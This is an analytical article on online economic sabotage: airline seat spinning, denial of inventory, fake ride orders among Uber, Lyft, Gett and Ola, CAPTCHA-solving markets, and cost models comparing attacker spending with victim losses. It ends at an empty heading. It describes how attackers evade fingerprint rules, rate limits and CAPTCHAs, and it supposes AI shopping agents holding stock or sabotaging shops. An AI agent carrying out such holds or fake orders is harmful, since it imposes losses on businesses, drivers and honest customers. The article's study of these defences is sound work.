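# Inventory-holding bots, fake orders, fake reviews and click fraud as precedents for economic sabotage by AI agents

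## What these attacks are and how their costs are counted

When a shopper puts an item in an online cart, the shop usually removes it from available stock so that nobody else can buy it before the shopper checks out. Retailers typically put an abandoned item back on sale after 10 to 15 minutes, according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360. A bot, which is software that follows a fixed script to act like a customer on a website, can add the item to a cart again as soon as it comes back. With enough carts, it can keep the page showing "sold out" all day while every unit sits unsold in the warehouse.

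Security specialists call this denial of inventory. It is one of several kinds of attack on online businesses. Others include buying up scarce goods for resale, placing orders with no intention of honouring them, posting false reviews and clicking on advertisements to run up the advertiser's bill. People have run such attacks for about two decades, using bots, fake accounts and hired workers. Some of the attacks amount to economic sabotage, which means imposing losses on a business or market, either as the aim or as an accepted means to a gain. AI agents are systems built on a language model that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, such as buying goods. An agent that can shop for its owner could also fill carts for someone who wants a shop to lose money, and the older cases give some idea of what that costs and who pays.

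### Definitions

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. For its *Automated Threats to Web Applications*, volunteers and sponsors reviewed research papers, industry reports and news stories to name the ways people misuse websites with software. It lists 21 automated threats, from testing stolen payment cards to denial of inventory.

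OWASP's *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* describes an attack in which the attacker holds items from a limited stock but never buys or confirms them, so that other users cannot get them. The definition covers goods in a cart, hotel rooms, restaurant tables and flight seats, as well as things that nobody sells, such as appointment slots and places in a queue. When the target is an airline, the attack is called seat spinning. The attacker reserves seats and renews each reservation when the temporary hold expires.

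Unlike someone who only holds stock, a scalper buys the goods. OWASP's *OAT-005 Scalping* describes obtaining scarce items in a way that a normal user could not manage by hand, tickets being the most familiar example, and then reselling them at a profit. The scalper has to pay for the stock and may fail to resell it, while holding stock requires no such outlay. The shop is also better off after scalping than after inventory holding, because it has made its sales.

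OWASP's *OAT-003 Ad Fraud* covers false counts of ad clicks and views. Fake reviews and fake orders have no entries of their own. Fake reviews fall under *OAT-016 Skewing* when they are meant to change a rating or other metric, and *OAT-017 Spamming* lists "review spam" among the kinds of questionable content that people add to public pages. Fake orders, such as false ride requests or table bookings, are closest to denial of inventory because they tie up a driver or a table.

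OWASP's scheme leaves out anything that people do by hand. Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues report in *When Features Gets Exploited* (2025) that security researchers at Amadeus, whose systems handle flight reservations for airlines, have caught people holding seats manually. The omission matters because the airline loses the same sale whether a script or a hired worker holds the seat.

Sources also disagree on whether denial of inventory is a kind of denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website until it stops responding. Chiapponi and colleagues treat it as one, but OWASP reserves the term "denial of service" for attacks that use up the server's own resources. OWASP's distinction seems more useful, because a shop can have nothing left to sell while its servers run normally, and an engineer who watches only the servers will see no attack.

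### Features that work as designed

The entries all involve what OWASP calls "misuse of inherent valid functionality". A cart hold, for example, is meant to keep an item available until an honest shopper checks out, but it reserves items for bots in the same way. Barracuda (2023), a security vendor, repeats a hypothetical case from OWASP's guidance in which an attacker books 90% of the seats on a flight that has no cancellation fee, then cancels them all just before departure. The airline allows both booking and cancelling, and its software has processed every request correctly, so engineers have no bug to patch.

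OWASP does count design flaws under the same heading, and an airline that lets a stranger hold most of a plane's seats for free has arguably designed its booking rules badly. But changing those rules is a commercial decision. The airline can ask for a deposit, shorten the hold or, as Chiapponi and colleagues suggest, keep long holds for trusted customers such as verified loyalty programme members. Each option would give some honest travellers worse booking terms than before.

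Websites commonly forbid such behaviour in their terms of service, but Chiapponi and colleagues call its legal status ambiguous, partly because a company must prove that requests from many addresses and devices belong to one scheme. The lawsuits they cite concern scraping, the bulk copying of public web pages. Scraping takes no stock away, so those cases are a weak guide to how a court would treat someone who deliberately kept a flight's seats from being sold.

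### What the defences depend on

A website that cannot remove the feature can try to limit how much of it one customer uses. To do this, it needs to tell customers apart, most simply by account. A purchase limit, the largest number of items a seller lets one customer buy, normally applies to each account, so it works if each account belongs to a different person. A single buyer with 25 accounts can get 100 items under a limit of four, which is roughly how ticket brokers have operated. In one example that Barracuda takes from OWASP, an attacker writes a script that registers invented people on a ride-hailing app and collects the credit the app gives for recruiting each new user.

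Sites therefore check the IP address each device connects from, which is the number the network uses to send replies back. A site can block an address or count what comes from it, but this helps only while the attacker has few addresses. A residential proxy service routes traffic through home internet connections, so that it seems to come from many households. Blocking one of those addresses may also block the people who live there.

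A browser fingerprint is the set of browser and device traits, such as screen size, operating system, language and memory, by which a site recognises a returning visitor. A defender who uses fingerprints relies on the attacker's traits staying the same. According to Chiapponi and colleagues, attackers now change these traits at intervals or copy combinations that are common among real customers, so a newly blocked bot can return looking like a different visitor. The researchers also doubt that simple behaviour analysis will work, because many detection systems look for visits with an unusual number of page requests, and a bot needs very few requests to hold a seat.

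Rate limits cap how often a visitor can do something in a given period. They work only if the attack needs many requests and the site counts the right thing. Chiapponi and colleagues report that in December 2022, attackers bought a few airline tickets with stolen cards, then had a bot repeatedly request the boarding passes by text message to phone numbers in 42 countries. This is SMS pumping, a fraud in which the attacker can earn a share of what phone companies receive for delivering the texts. The site had no cap on messages per booking, and staff learned of the attack only when total requests set off a general limit. By then, texts to Uzbekistan had risen by 160,209%. Removing the text-message option stopped the attack, but other customers could no longer get their boarding passes by text.

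The last of the common defences is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for a person and hard for a computer. It assumes that an attacker who wants to act thousands of times must use software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues showed in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that this assumption no longer held. They studied the market for solved puzzles both as customers and as hired solvers, and found firms that passed the puzzles to low-paid workers for as little as $1 per thousand, down from about $10 a few years earlier. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) puts current prices at $1 to $4 per thousand, even for newer puzzles that also track the visitor's behaviour. According to that paper, the weakness is that nothing ties the proof of a solved puzzle to the browser that needed it, so a worker elsewhere can supply it.

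AI models can solve many of the puzzles too. *COGNITION* (2025) tested models that read both images and text, and found an expected cost below ten cents per success for the puzzle types they handled well. But ten cents a puzzle is $100 per thousand, so this figure alone does not show that models are cheaper than hired workers. Six harder types cost ten to a hundred times as much at late-2025 prices, though newer models may have changed that.

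A CAPTCHA still has some value despite this. Motoyama and colleagues argued for judging it by comparing the price of a solution with what the attacker can earn from whatever it protects. The same reasoning applies to the other defences. To pass as one more customer, an attacker may need another email address or phone number, another home connection, another plausible device and another solved puzzle. The total cost of these is the identity cost, which is what an attacker pays for one more account that the platform accepts as a separate customer. If it is close to zero, a purchase limit restrains only honest people, because attackers can get around it by opening more accounts.

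### Motives

OWASP names three groups that commit ad fraud: owners of the websites that display the ads, competitors and vandals. Website owners get paid for each false click, competitors want to use up a rival's advertising budget, and vandals just want to do damage. The same three motives of profit, competitive advantage and pure disruption fit the rest of these attacks reasonably well.

Chiapponi and colleagues describe denial-of-inventory attackers who hold goods or appointments to resell them at inflated prices, and others who empty a competitor's stock so that its customers go elsewhere. Some only want to disrupt the business. The researchers also describe a traveller who holds cheap fares without paying, waits for the price to drop and then buys a ticket legitimately. The motive there is also profit, although the traveller resells nothing. It is often impossible to tell the motive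 from a booking log, since a held seat looks the same in all of these cases.

Most of the well-documented attackers, such as ticket brokers, console resellers, sellers of false reviews and people who faked music streams, were after money, which leaves bank records and resale listings that investigators can follow. Their profit motive limits what we can learn from these cases about sabotage. A reseller needs the shop to stay open and its goods to stay desirable, and gives up when the work stops being profitable, but a saboteur may be content to lose money. A defence that drove resellers away by making their business unprofitable might not have stopped someone whose aim was the damage itself.

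### A simple cost model

One can put the profit-seeker's decision in a line. Let *g* be the gain from one account, *i* the identity cost, *l* the labour, *m* the money at risk and *p* the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. All five are amounts per account. The attack pays when

*g* > *i* + *l* + *m* + *p*.

Money at risk is what the attacker stands to lose on stock or deposits. It can be the largest cost for a scalper and is about zero for someone who only fills carts. The formula leaves out fixed costs such as writing software. An attacker spreads these over all the accounts, but they can still determine which method the attacker uses. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a program that cost $10,000 to write. It would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand, and the website would probably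 change its puzzles before then.

The victim's losses need to be counted separately. They include sales lost while the stock was unavailable, the cost of the checks the business adds in response, and the honest customers those checks turn away. The attacker has no financial reason to keep these losses small.

Suppose a shop has 300 units of a toy for a weekend sale, with a profit of $20 on each and a limit of three per customer. An attacker with 100 accounts holds all of them for 48 hours. Each hold expires after 15 minutes, so each account must renew it 192 times, and every renewal requires solving a CAPTCHA, which costs $2 per thousand. Without the attack, the shop would have sold 240 toys during the sale. It makes 60 of those sales the following week, loses the other 180, and returns its unsold toys to the supplier at cost. It then adds a phone check, which puts off 40 honest customers.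 All the numbers are invented except the CAPTCHA price and the length of each hold, which fall within the ranges given above.

| Who pays | Item | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Accounts | 100 × $0.50 | $50.00 |
| Attacker | CAPTCHAs | 19,200 × $0.002 | $38.40 |
| Attacker | Labour and proxies | flat sum | $40.00 |
| Attacker | Money at risk | no purchases | $0.00 |
| Attacker | Expected penalty | 1% × $1,000 | $10.00 |
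| **Attacker** | **Total** | | **$138.40** |
| Shop | Lost sales | 180 × $20 | $3,600 |
| Shop | New checks and staff time | flat sum | $500 |
| Shop | Honest customers turned away | 40 × $20 | $800 |
| **Shop** | **Total** | | **$4,900** |

The shop loses about $35 for every dollar the attacker spends. On its own, the attack loses money because the attacker earns nothing from the held toys. But if the attacker is a rival shop that picks up half of the 180 lost buyers at the same profit per toy, it gains $1,800 by spending $138.40. That $1,800 moves from one shop to the other, so their combined loss is smaller than the victim's loss.

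In this example, raising the cost of an identity is a much stronger defence than lowering the purchase limit. If the shop cuts its limit from three toys to one, the attacker needs 300 accounts, but the attack still costs only $315.20, and families with two children can no longer buy two toys on one account. If the limit stays at three and the cost of each identity rises from 50 cents to $20, the attack costs $2,088.40 and the rival no longer profits from it. An attacker who only wanted to hurt the shop could still do $4,900 of damage for less than half that sum.

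Email spam shows the same imbalance. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. This ratio of roughly 100 to 1 is probably too low, because it compares costs in one country with revenue from all countries, and counts that revenue before the spammers' expenses.

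Few of the attacks on shops and platforms have estimates of that quality. Much of the published material comes from companies that sell bot protection. Chiapponi and colleagues, whose own employer has a stake in the subject, warn that such material serves mainly as marketing and typically contains no data analysis. Victims' figures can be just as hard to check. In 2023 Elon Musk said that Twitter was losing about $60 million a year to SMS pumping through its login codes, but no independent source has confirmed this. Twitter responded by restricting text-message codes to paying subscribers. The cost bearer is the party that finally pays for an attack. In this case it was partly ordinary users, who had to pay for the codes or do without them.

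## Airline seats held and never bought

An airline website usually holds a chosen seat for a traveller before asking for payment. On the sites that Amadeus manages, the hold lasts from 30 minutes to several hours, depending on the airline. Chiapponi and colleagues describe seat spinning on three airlines, which they call A, B and C. They believe their paper is the first to cover the subject with data from the businesses under attack.

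### A single flight in May 2022

In May 2022 somebody began holding seats on one Airline A flight through reservations for six people, requesting a new hold as soon as the previous one expired. Most of the airline's reservations that year were for one or two people. Airline A ran hundreds of flights a week, yet the attack on this one flight visibly raised the share of six-person reservations across the whole airline.

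Large parties let the attackers block more seats with each request. The airline accepted parties larger than six, but the researchers suspect that the attackers stayed below the maximum because parties that large are rare enough to set off an alarm.

Amadeus responded with a temporary cap on party size. The paper's text gives the cap as four passengers, while a figure caption gives it as "less than 9". Four is more likely to be right, because a limit of eight would still have allowed parties of six, and the same figure shows a marked rise in reservations for four in the week after the change. Some of that rise came from honest groups, who also had to fit the new limit. But the targeted flight kept receiving many reservations for exactly four people, so the attackers had apparently switched to the new maximum.

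The team then studied the browser fingerprints behind the false reservations and wrote rules to block them. On average, the attackers changed their browser and device details within 5.3 hours of each new rule. If a rule blocked them completely until then, and each hold lasted half an hour, it would have prevented about ten rounds of holds. That would help on a flight that was still selling. The paper does not report whether the seats went back on sale during those hours, how many seats the attackers held or how much the airline lost.

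The holding stopped two days before departure, and the paper gives no motive. Someone who wanted the plane to leave empty had reason to continue, so whoever held the seats may have been waiting to buy at a lower fare. It could also have been a rival that had already picked up the lost customers, or the holding could have stopped because the airline required immediate payment close to departure.

Chiapponi and colleagues infer from the attackers' quick reactions that the bots probably used some form of artificial intelligence. The evidence for this is thin, because a person who checked an ordinary script a few times a day and edited its settings could have reacted as quickly.

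### What gave later attackers away

According to the researchers, attackers now start with small parties, which makes their reservations look more like everyone else's. They still have to enter a name for each passenger. Some type random letters, which are easy to spot, and others reuse the same names.

In October 2024 an attacker on Airline B used the same name for the first passenger in every reservation but changed the birthdate systematically. The other passengers' names also recurred with different birthdates. This pattern suggested that the attacker used a script, and the researchers suspected that a flaw in the site let it accept repeated reservations under one name. The repetition helped them find the false reservations and stop the attack.

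A person apparently made the seat holds on Airline C by hand in December 2024. Staff noticed an unusually high number of holds and found the same set of passenger names in different orders, with a few small misspellings. The attacker used many IP addresses, but the names linked the reservations. The researchers took the misspellings as a sign that someone had typed the names by hand, though a script can also produce misspellings. They think the most likely motive for manual attempts is to secure particular seats on an upcoming flight, a trick that some people advertise on social media.

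Bot detection does not flag a person typing at a keyboard, so the names were the more useful clue. They may become less useful, because an attacker can easily invent a new, plausible name for every reservation. The researchers might never have noticed an attacker who did this. The two cases therefore show that matching names catches careless attackers, but they give no estimate of how many careful ones it misses.

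### A passenger penalised by American Airlines

Amadeus and most others who publish on this subject have a commercial interest in it. The security company Thales reported that the travel sector drew 27% of all bot activity in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Plane tickets are getting more expensive*. That figure covers bots of every kind and does not show how many seats they held.

An independent record exists for one much smaller case. The US Department of Transportation's *Order of Dismissal* (2016) concerns Joel Hayes, who had booked a return trip from Austin to London for March 2014 and asked to upgrade to business class with frequent-flyer miles and cash. American Airlines soon upgraded the flight home but not the flight out. As departure approached, Hayes repeatedly started new bookings under placeholder names and stopped before pressing "Hold". Hayes said the only aim was to see which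 seats were free.

American counted 28 of these unfinished bookings in the 96 hours before the flight. It said they had taken 45 premium seats out of its inventory for a total of more than 41 hours, and accused Hayes of blocking the seats to keep one free for the upgrade. The airline took 60,000 miles from Hayes's account and refused the upgrade.

Hayes complained to the department, which dismissed the complaint. It reasoned that the website offered an easier way to see the seat map, and that a reasonable customer would not enter made-up names 28 times in four days. It did not decide whether Hayes had meant to misuse the system, and it rejected American's term "fictitious bookings" because Hayes had never completed a booking in the ordinary sense. According to the order, the airline's system took seats off sale for a visitor who had neither paid nor asked for a hold, and American had not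 warned customers of this. An AI shopping agent that abandons its bookings could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

The travel blog View from the Wing says passengers often used to hold premium seats to protect their chance of an upgrade, then cancel just before the flight. According to the blog, airlines now look for several bookings from one IP address that all end unpaid or refunded, then try to trace them to someone on the flight. This works against passengers with frequent-flyer miles to lose, but an attacker who never plans to board has nothing the airline can take away.

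### How many reservations an attack needs

To keep *S* seats unavailable for *T* hours, with holds that last *h* hours and parties of *k* people, an attacker must make

(*S* / *k*) × (*T* / *h*)

reservations. The first part is the number of parties that fill the seats, and the second is the number of times each party must take its seats during the attack.

Holding 150 seats for 24 hours, with half-hour holds and parties of six, takes 25 × 48, or 1,200 reservations. That is 50 an hour, which one script can manage. Capping parties at four raises the total only to 38 × 48, or 1,824. Even a cap of one, which would stop couples from booking together, raises it only to 7,200. If holds last four hours, an attacker booking parties of six needs only 150 reservations.

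In the American Airlines case, if the 41 hours are a sum over all 45 seats, each seat was off sale for about 55 minutes, which is within the range of hold times on Amadeus's sites. Blocking 150 seats for a day takes 3,600 seat-hours, nearly 90 times what one passenger tied up over four days of checking by hand.

These totals matter less to the attacker than the price of each reservation. If the site requires a solved CAPTCHA for each one, at the $2 per thousand assumed in the toy example, the 1,200 reservations cost $2.40 a day and the 1,800 cost $3.60. The cap on party size therefore adds $1.20 to the attacker's daily bill. The cap may still help the airline a little, because more requests for one flight are easier to notice.

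### Shorter holds, deposits and fees

Shortening the hold has the same weakness. A ten-minute hold triples the number of reservations needed to 3,600, but at these prices the puzzles cost only $7.20. Meanwhile, a parent entering passport details for four people, or a traveller whose bank is slow to approve a payment, may lose the seats and have to start again.

A refundable deposit works differently because the attacker needs money up front. At $20 a seat, holding 150 seats ties up $3,000 if the airline returns each deposit as soon as the hold ends. If refunds take longer than a day, the attacker needs another $3,000 for each half-hour renewal, bringing the total to $144,000 in the first day. Slow refunds make the deposit a much stronger defence, but honest travellers who decide against a flight must also wait for their money.

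A non-refundable fee of $1 per seat for each half-hour hold would make blocking all 150 seats cost $7,200 a day. An attacker would save nothing by holding seats for six people at a time, because the fee is charged per seat. The airline can credit the fee towards the fare, so that only people who do not buy lose it. The fee would have to rise with the length of the hold, because a flat $1 per seat for 24 hours would let an attacker block the whole flight for $150 a day.

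The table compares these rules for 150 seats over 24 hours. It counts only CAPTCHAs, deposits and fees, and the deposit and fee amounts are invented.

| Booking rule | Reservations | Attacker's cost | Burden on honest travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free half-hour hold, parties of six | 1,200 | $2.40 | None |
| Free half-hour hold, parties of four | 1,800 | $3.60 | Larger groups must split up |
| Free ten-minute hold, parties of six | 3,600 | $7.20 | Slow buyers may have to start again |
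| Half-hour hold, $20 refundable deposit per seat | 1,200 | $2.40, plus at least $3,000 tied up | Money unavailable until the refund arrives |
| Half-hour hold, $1 non-refundable fee per seat | 1,200 | $7,202.40 | $1 per seat for those who do not buy |

A fee also reduces the damage, because the airline earns something from the blocked seats. But a saboteur with a large budget might pay it anyway, and one who puts the deposit or fee on a stolen card pays only the price of the card. The airline will probably have to return the money when the cardholder complains. In the boarding-pass fraud of December 2022, only ticket holders could use the text-message feature, but the attackers used stolen cards to buy tickets, and the number of boarding passes sent rose by about 25%.

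A US federal regulation (eCFR) limits how far airlines can change these terms. If a reservation is made a week or more before departure, the airline must either hold it at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours or let the customer cancel it without penalty during that time. Under the first option, an attacker could block 150 seats for a day with only 25 free reservations.

The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2015) directed American Airlines to stop violating this rule. One Mile at a Time's *What We Can Learn From The DOT's Ruling On Mistake Fares* describes what appears to be the same dispute, in which the airline cancelled 605 held tickets before the guaranteed hold ran out. An airline that has promised a 24-hour hold therefore cannot cut it short just because bookings look odd.

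The second option, free cancellation, protects the airline better because an attacker has to pay the full fare and wait for a refund. At $300 a ticket, holding 150 seats would tie up $45,000. American was once the only major US carrier to offer the unpaid hold instead of free cancellation. Consumerist's *24-hour hold* reports that this led to costly confusion for some travellers, and that the airline decided to switch. Travellers who cannot spare the fare for a few days are worse off under the new policy.

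### Requiring real names

An airline can guard against bookings under false names by asking for proof that the passenger exists. Bangladesh tried this in 2025, against travel agencies and airlines rather than bots. The Financial Express reported that the president of the country's travel agents' association told reporters some airlines flying to the Middle East blocked group seats two to three months ahead under the names of selected agencies, without passports or visas. The association blamed this practice for much of the rise in fares.

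On 11 February 2025 the civil aviation ministry ordered that every booking include the passenger's name, passport number and a photocopy of the passport. Airlines had to cancel a booking automatically if no ticket was issued in the passenger's name within 72 hours, the news agency UNB reported. Airlines and agencies had seven days to finalise sales of group seats they had already blocked and to supply the passengers' details.

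The Financial Express reported the following month that airlines had released blocked tickets and that reservation systems were showing more seats. The travel agents' association, which had campaigned for the rule, claimed that fares had fallen by 75%. Fares to cities such as Jeddah and Madinah also depend on the pilgrimage season, so the rule may account for only part of the fall.

The improvement may not have lasted. The Financial Express later reported allegations that some airlines were booking seats under fictitious names and changing the names a few days before the flight to resell the tickets at higher prices. A passport rule does little if the airline that should check the passports profits from the blocked seats, or if a seller can replace one passenger with another at no cost. By October the government had proposed a law with severe penalties for people and agencies that stockpile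 tickets, according to the Bangladesh Monitor's *Draft Civil Aviation (Amendment) Ordinance 2025* (2025).

### Limits per user, trusted customers and decoys

Chiapponi and colleagues report that capping party size and using fingerprint rules failed to end the May 2022 seat-spinning attack, while matching passenger details worked in both 2024 cases. They also recommend several other measures without testing them on seat holding.

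One defense is to limit how often each user can hold a seat. If the site allows three holds per account per day, the attack on 150 seats needs 400 accounts. These cost $200 at 50 cents each and $8,000 at $20 each, so the limit's strength depends on how much a new account costs. A limit tied to an IP address or browser fingerprint would have done little to stop the May 2022 attackers, who routinely changed both.

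Offering long holds only to loyalty programme members looks like the most promising of the untested ideas, because it ties each hold to an account that took time to build and that the airline can penalise. American could penalise Hayes by taking 60,000 miles only because Hayes had that many in an account. But people who fly rarely would have to pay at once or accept a very short hold, and thieves would have a new reason to break into loyalty accounts.

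The researchers also suggest that airlines silently send suspected attackers to a decoy copy of the booking site. The attackers would believe they were holding seats while the real ones stayed on sale. Not knowing that the airline had spotted them, they would have less reason to change their fingerprints every few hours. In *Scraping airlines bots*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues had already built a platform that imitates airline sites and can change the prices it displays, and tried it on bots that copy fares.

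A decoy is probably harder to sustain against someone who holds seats than against a bot that copies fares. The bot may have no quick way to tell that a price is false, but a seat-spinner can look at the flight as an ordinary visitor and see that the seats are still for sale. The airline must also identify the attacker correctly before using the decoy. If it sends an honest traveller there by mistake, that traveller will think a seat is held when somebody else can still buy it.

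Security vendors tend to recommend watching how visitors behave. Cequence (2026) calls behavioural analysis essential to stopping seat spinning. Chiapponi and colleagues think newer methods, such as tracking mouse movements, look promising, but they knew of no study that had applied them to seat-holding bots. Even a method that recognised every bot would have missed Airline C's attacker if that attacker was really a person typing names by hand.

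## Fake ride orders and other requests made to disrupt

Spinning airline seats ties up stock, but a fake ride order also ties up a driver, who spends time and fuel going to meet a passenger who does not intend to travel. In the best-known cases, from 2013 and 2014, people ordered the cars on their phones, without bots. Ride-hailing companies in the United States were then competing for the same drivers and passengers.

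### Uber's orders on Gett

CNNMoney (2014) reported that in January 2014 Uber employees in New York ordered and cancelled more than 100 cars from Gett, a smaller rival, within three days. CNNMoney saw order forms listing more than a dozen Uber employees, including a general manager and the company's social media strategist. Gett's app gave passengers the driver's phone number, so Uber's staff could collect numbers by ordering cars. An Uber employee then texted the drivers and offered them money to switch.

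Mobile Marketing Magazine's *GetTaxi Blames Rival Uber for Denial-of-service Attack* (2014) reported nearly 200 fake bookings. The best figure is probably 134, because a Business Insider reporter reviewed documents at Gett's office that seemed to confirm it (*GetTaxi Driver Describes Getting Ambushed By Uber*).

Uber admitted placing the orders. In its *Statement on NYC Driver Outreach* (2014), it apologised for being "too aggressive", but said that its staff had cancelled within seconds, that drivers had lost no time and that it had paid the cancellation fees. Gett's chief executive, Jing Herman, said some Uber staff had waited until the car arrived, and Gett said many of the charges were still pending. Uber's New York general manager told Weiss that the orders "had nothing to do with sabotage" (*Uber Acknowledges Nasty Ploy to Sabotage a Competitor*, 2014).

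Gett said it quickly blocked the orders. It could also have removed the reason for them by giving passengers only temporary numbers for their drivers, as Uber did, according to Business Insider. Uber's staff could not then have built a lasting list of drivers to text, and honest passengers would hardly have noticed the change.

### Lyft's count of cancelled rides

Lyft made a larger allegation that August. It said 177 Uber employees around the country had ordered and cancelled 5,560 Lyft rides since 3 October 2013, according to CNNMoney's *Uber's dirty tricks quantified* (2014).

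Lyft's drivers reported that some passengers had said they worked for Uber. Lyft searched for other accounts with those passengers' phone numbers and counted the cancelled rides on all the accounts. One passenger, whom seven drivers had identified as a recruiter, cancelled 300 rides between 26 May and 10 June. Lyft found 21 other accounts with the same phone number, which brought the total to 1,524 cancellations. Another recruiter had 14 accounts and 680 cancellations.

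Changes of plan are unlikely to explain 1,524 cancellations, but the evidence against most of the others is weaker. Without the two heaviest users, the total falls to 3,356 cancellations by 175 people, or about two a month each. Someone who uses Lyft often might cancel that many rides for ordinary reasons, and Lyft's count included no comparison with other frequent passengers.

The method also depended on what passengers had told drivers about working for Uber. According to The Next Web's *Uber denies Lyft accusation that its employees canceled thousands of rides* (2014), Uber called the allegation "patently false" and said thousands of its ordinary riders had recruited drivers in return for Uber credits. Some of the 177 may have been such riders, but CNNMoney pointed out that a freelance recruiter would gain nothing by cancelling before meeting the driver. CNNMoney also found nothing to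 suggest that Uber's head office had ordered the cancellations or known about them.

Uber then accused Lyft of the same thing, saying that Lyft's drivers and employees, including one of Lyft's founders, had cancelled 12,900 Uber trips, according to UK Tech News' *Uber vs. Lyft* (2014). Lyft denied this. Uber did not explain in its statement how it had counted the trips, and the total could include cancellations by many Lyft drivers who were simply using Uber as passengers.

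### Recruiting drivers or disrupting a rival

Two weeks later The Verge published leaked documents about an Uber programme called SLOG, short for "Supplying Long-term Operations Growth". Uber gave contractors phones and credit cards to open Lyft accounts under cover, according to Business Insider's *OPERATION SLOG*. Uber instructed them to order a ride, chat with the driver, and fill out a form if the driver seemed open to working for Uber. Contractors could earn commissions of up to $750 for each driver they recruited, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Investigation details Uber's coordinated plan for undermining the competition*.

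A recruiter who takes and pays for a ride has not placed a fake order. The driver earns a fare, though perhaps a small one, since Lyft drivers complained that recruiters took short trips. Uber made the same point in its defence, saying that recruiting a driver "means taking a ride". It also said that it never intentionally cancelled rides, but its apology to Gett's drivers seven months earlier contradicts that.

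The documents suggest why recruiters might cancel so often. Entrepreneur's *Inside ‘Operation SLOG,’ Uber’s Plan for Crushing Competitors* quoted an email telling them to wait between requests "so you do not have to cancel on the same driver". A recruiter who had already approached a driver had no reason to ride with that driver again and risked being recognised. In a place with few drivers, a busy recruiter would soon cancel most orders. The Verge's *Lyft says Uber’s recruiting tactics caused drivers to lose money* reported Lyft's claim that recruiters cancelled about 85% of the rides they ordered.

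Recruitment therefore explains most of what is known about these orders, and nobody has shown that Uber set out to strand Lyft's passengers. The orders could still count as economic sabotage if Uber accepted the losses as a means to its gain. An unnamed contractor told The Verge that Uber knew the practice took business from Lyft drivers and encouraged it, but the claim rests on that contractor's account alone.

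Uber made a clearer allegation of disruption in 2016, this time as the alleged victim. It sued Ola, its main rival in India, alleging that Ola had created 93,859 false rider accounts and made 405,649 false bookings, according to Bar & Bench's *Cab wars*. Uber's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the aim was to keep Uber's drivers busy. The lawyer also spoke of "over 50,000" fake cancellations, which is hard to reconcile with the number of false bookings in the petition.

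Uber investigated after drivers complained, according to Reuters' *Uber v Ola* (2016). Uber said it traced 660 of the accounts to a building that housed Ola's Pune office, and most of the rest to the area around Ola's Bengaluru office. Ola denied the allegations. A source close to Ola said anyone could have compiled Uber's list of supposed Ola employees from public information in a few hours. Reuters called dozens of the phone numbers in the court papers and found most out of service. It could not verify either side's account.

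### Who lost, and what a fee can do

Lyft said that drivers in Orange County, California, who usually earned $36.20 an hour, made $18.60 an hour when Uber's recruiters were active. It reported smaller falls of 12% in San Francisco and 24% around Los Angeles airport. These figures come from an angry rival, and earnings also vary with the hour and the day. But a few recruiters could plausibly do that much harm in a small area, even if 5,560 cancellations over ten months had little effect on Lyft as a whole.

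Defending against these tactics could also harm drivers. When Uber prepared to launch in Tel Aviv later in 2014, its staff took Gett rides there and tried to recruit the drivers. Gett closed the accounts of an estimated 100 to 160 drivers it believed had switched to Uber. One driver told Business Insider that they had turned down a recruiter but still lost a full day's fares because Gett suspected them and disabled their account.

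A cancellation fee can move part of the loss back to whoever placed the order. One driver interviewed for Fortune's *In price wars, some Uber and Lyft drivers feel the crunch* (2014) averaged $20 an hour on slow days and $30 on busy ones. At $25 an hour, a driver who spends 12 minutes on a fake order loses $5 of income and wastes fuel. A $5 fee replaces the income if the driver receives all of it. If the platform keeps 20%, the share Uber was taking from rides at the time, the fee has to be $6.25. Neither fee compensates the next passenger for the longer wait.

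The fee that deters the attacker may be quite different, because it depends on what the attacker gains. Suppose each fake order costs a rival company 50 cents in labour and accounts, and consider two ways it could profit:

- It wants passengers. One fake order in three sends a frustrated customer to its own app, where it earns $3 from the ride. The average gain is $1 per order, so any fee above 50 cents makes the attack unprofitable.
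- It wants drivers. One order in a hundred produces a recruit, for whom it would pay $750. The average gain is $7.50, so the fee has to exceed $7.

The table shows the results for three fees, assuming the driver receives the whole fee. All the inputs are invented except the driver's hourly income and the $750 commission.

| Fee | Rival seeking passengers, per order | Rival seeking drivers, per order | Driver, per order |
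|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | gains $0.50 | gains $7.00 | loses $5.00 |
| $5 | loses $4.50 | gains $2.00 | breaks even |
| $10 | loses $9.50 | loses $3.00 | gains $5.00 |

A fee that fully compensates the driver can thus leave the recruiter with a profit.

Researchers have estimated the threshold with much more detailed models. *Zubers Against Zlyfts Apocalypse* (2016) treats a city's taxis as a network of queues, in which customers arrive in each area and the operator sends empty cars where they are needed. The attacker uses fake reservations to take control of some cars and directs them to do the most damage. To show how precise this could be, the researchers cleared taxis from an area of simulated Manhattan shaped like the word "Cal". Using data from 75 million taxi trips, they found that the attacker gained less from each additional fake reservation, and that making each attack cost more than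 $15 could protect services in New York.

Thai, Bayen and Yuan (2018), in *Resiliency of Mobility-as-a-Service Systems to Denial-of-Service Attacks*, extended the model, calibrated it on a billion taxi rides and again arrived at a threshold of $15. This threshold applies only to attackers seeking a profit. A $15 fee would also be hard on an honest passenger who cancels because a meeting runs late, and it might exceed the fare.

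A cancellation fee also has to be collected, and Gett alleged that one of the accounts used against it had a fake credit card. In India, Uber says it compensated the driver for each cancelled booking. That protected drivers better than a fee nobody paid, but it left Uber with what its lawyer called huge losses.

A platform could spare most honest passengers by charging only those who cancel repeatedly, but it would have to recognise the same person across accounts. The person who cancelled the most Lyft rides had 22 accounts on one phone number, so a limit per number would have stopped most of those 1,524 cancellations. But Uber's contractors could ask for disposable phones, and Uber alleged that the accounts in India had untraceable numbers. Against such attackers, the limit adds only the price of another number to the cost of a new identity.

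### Disruption with nothing to resell

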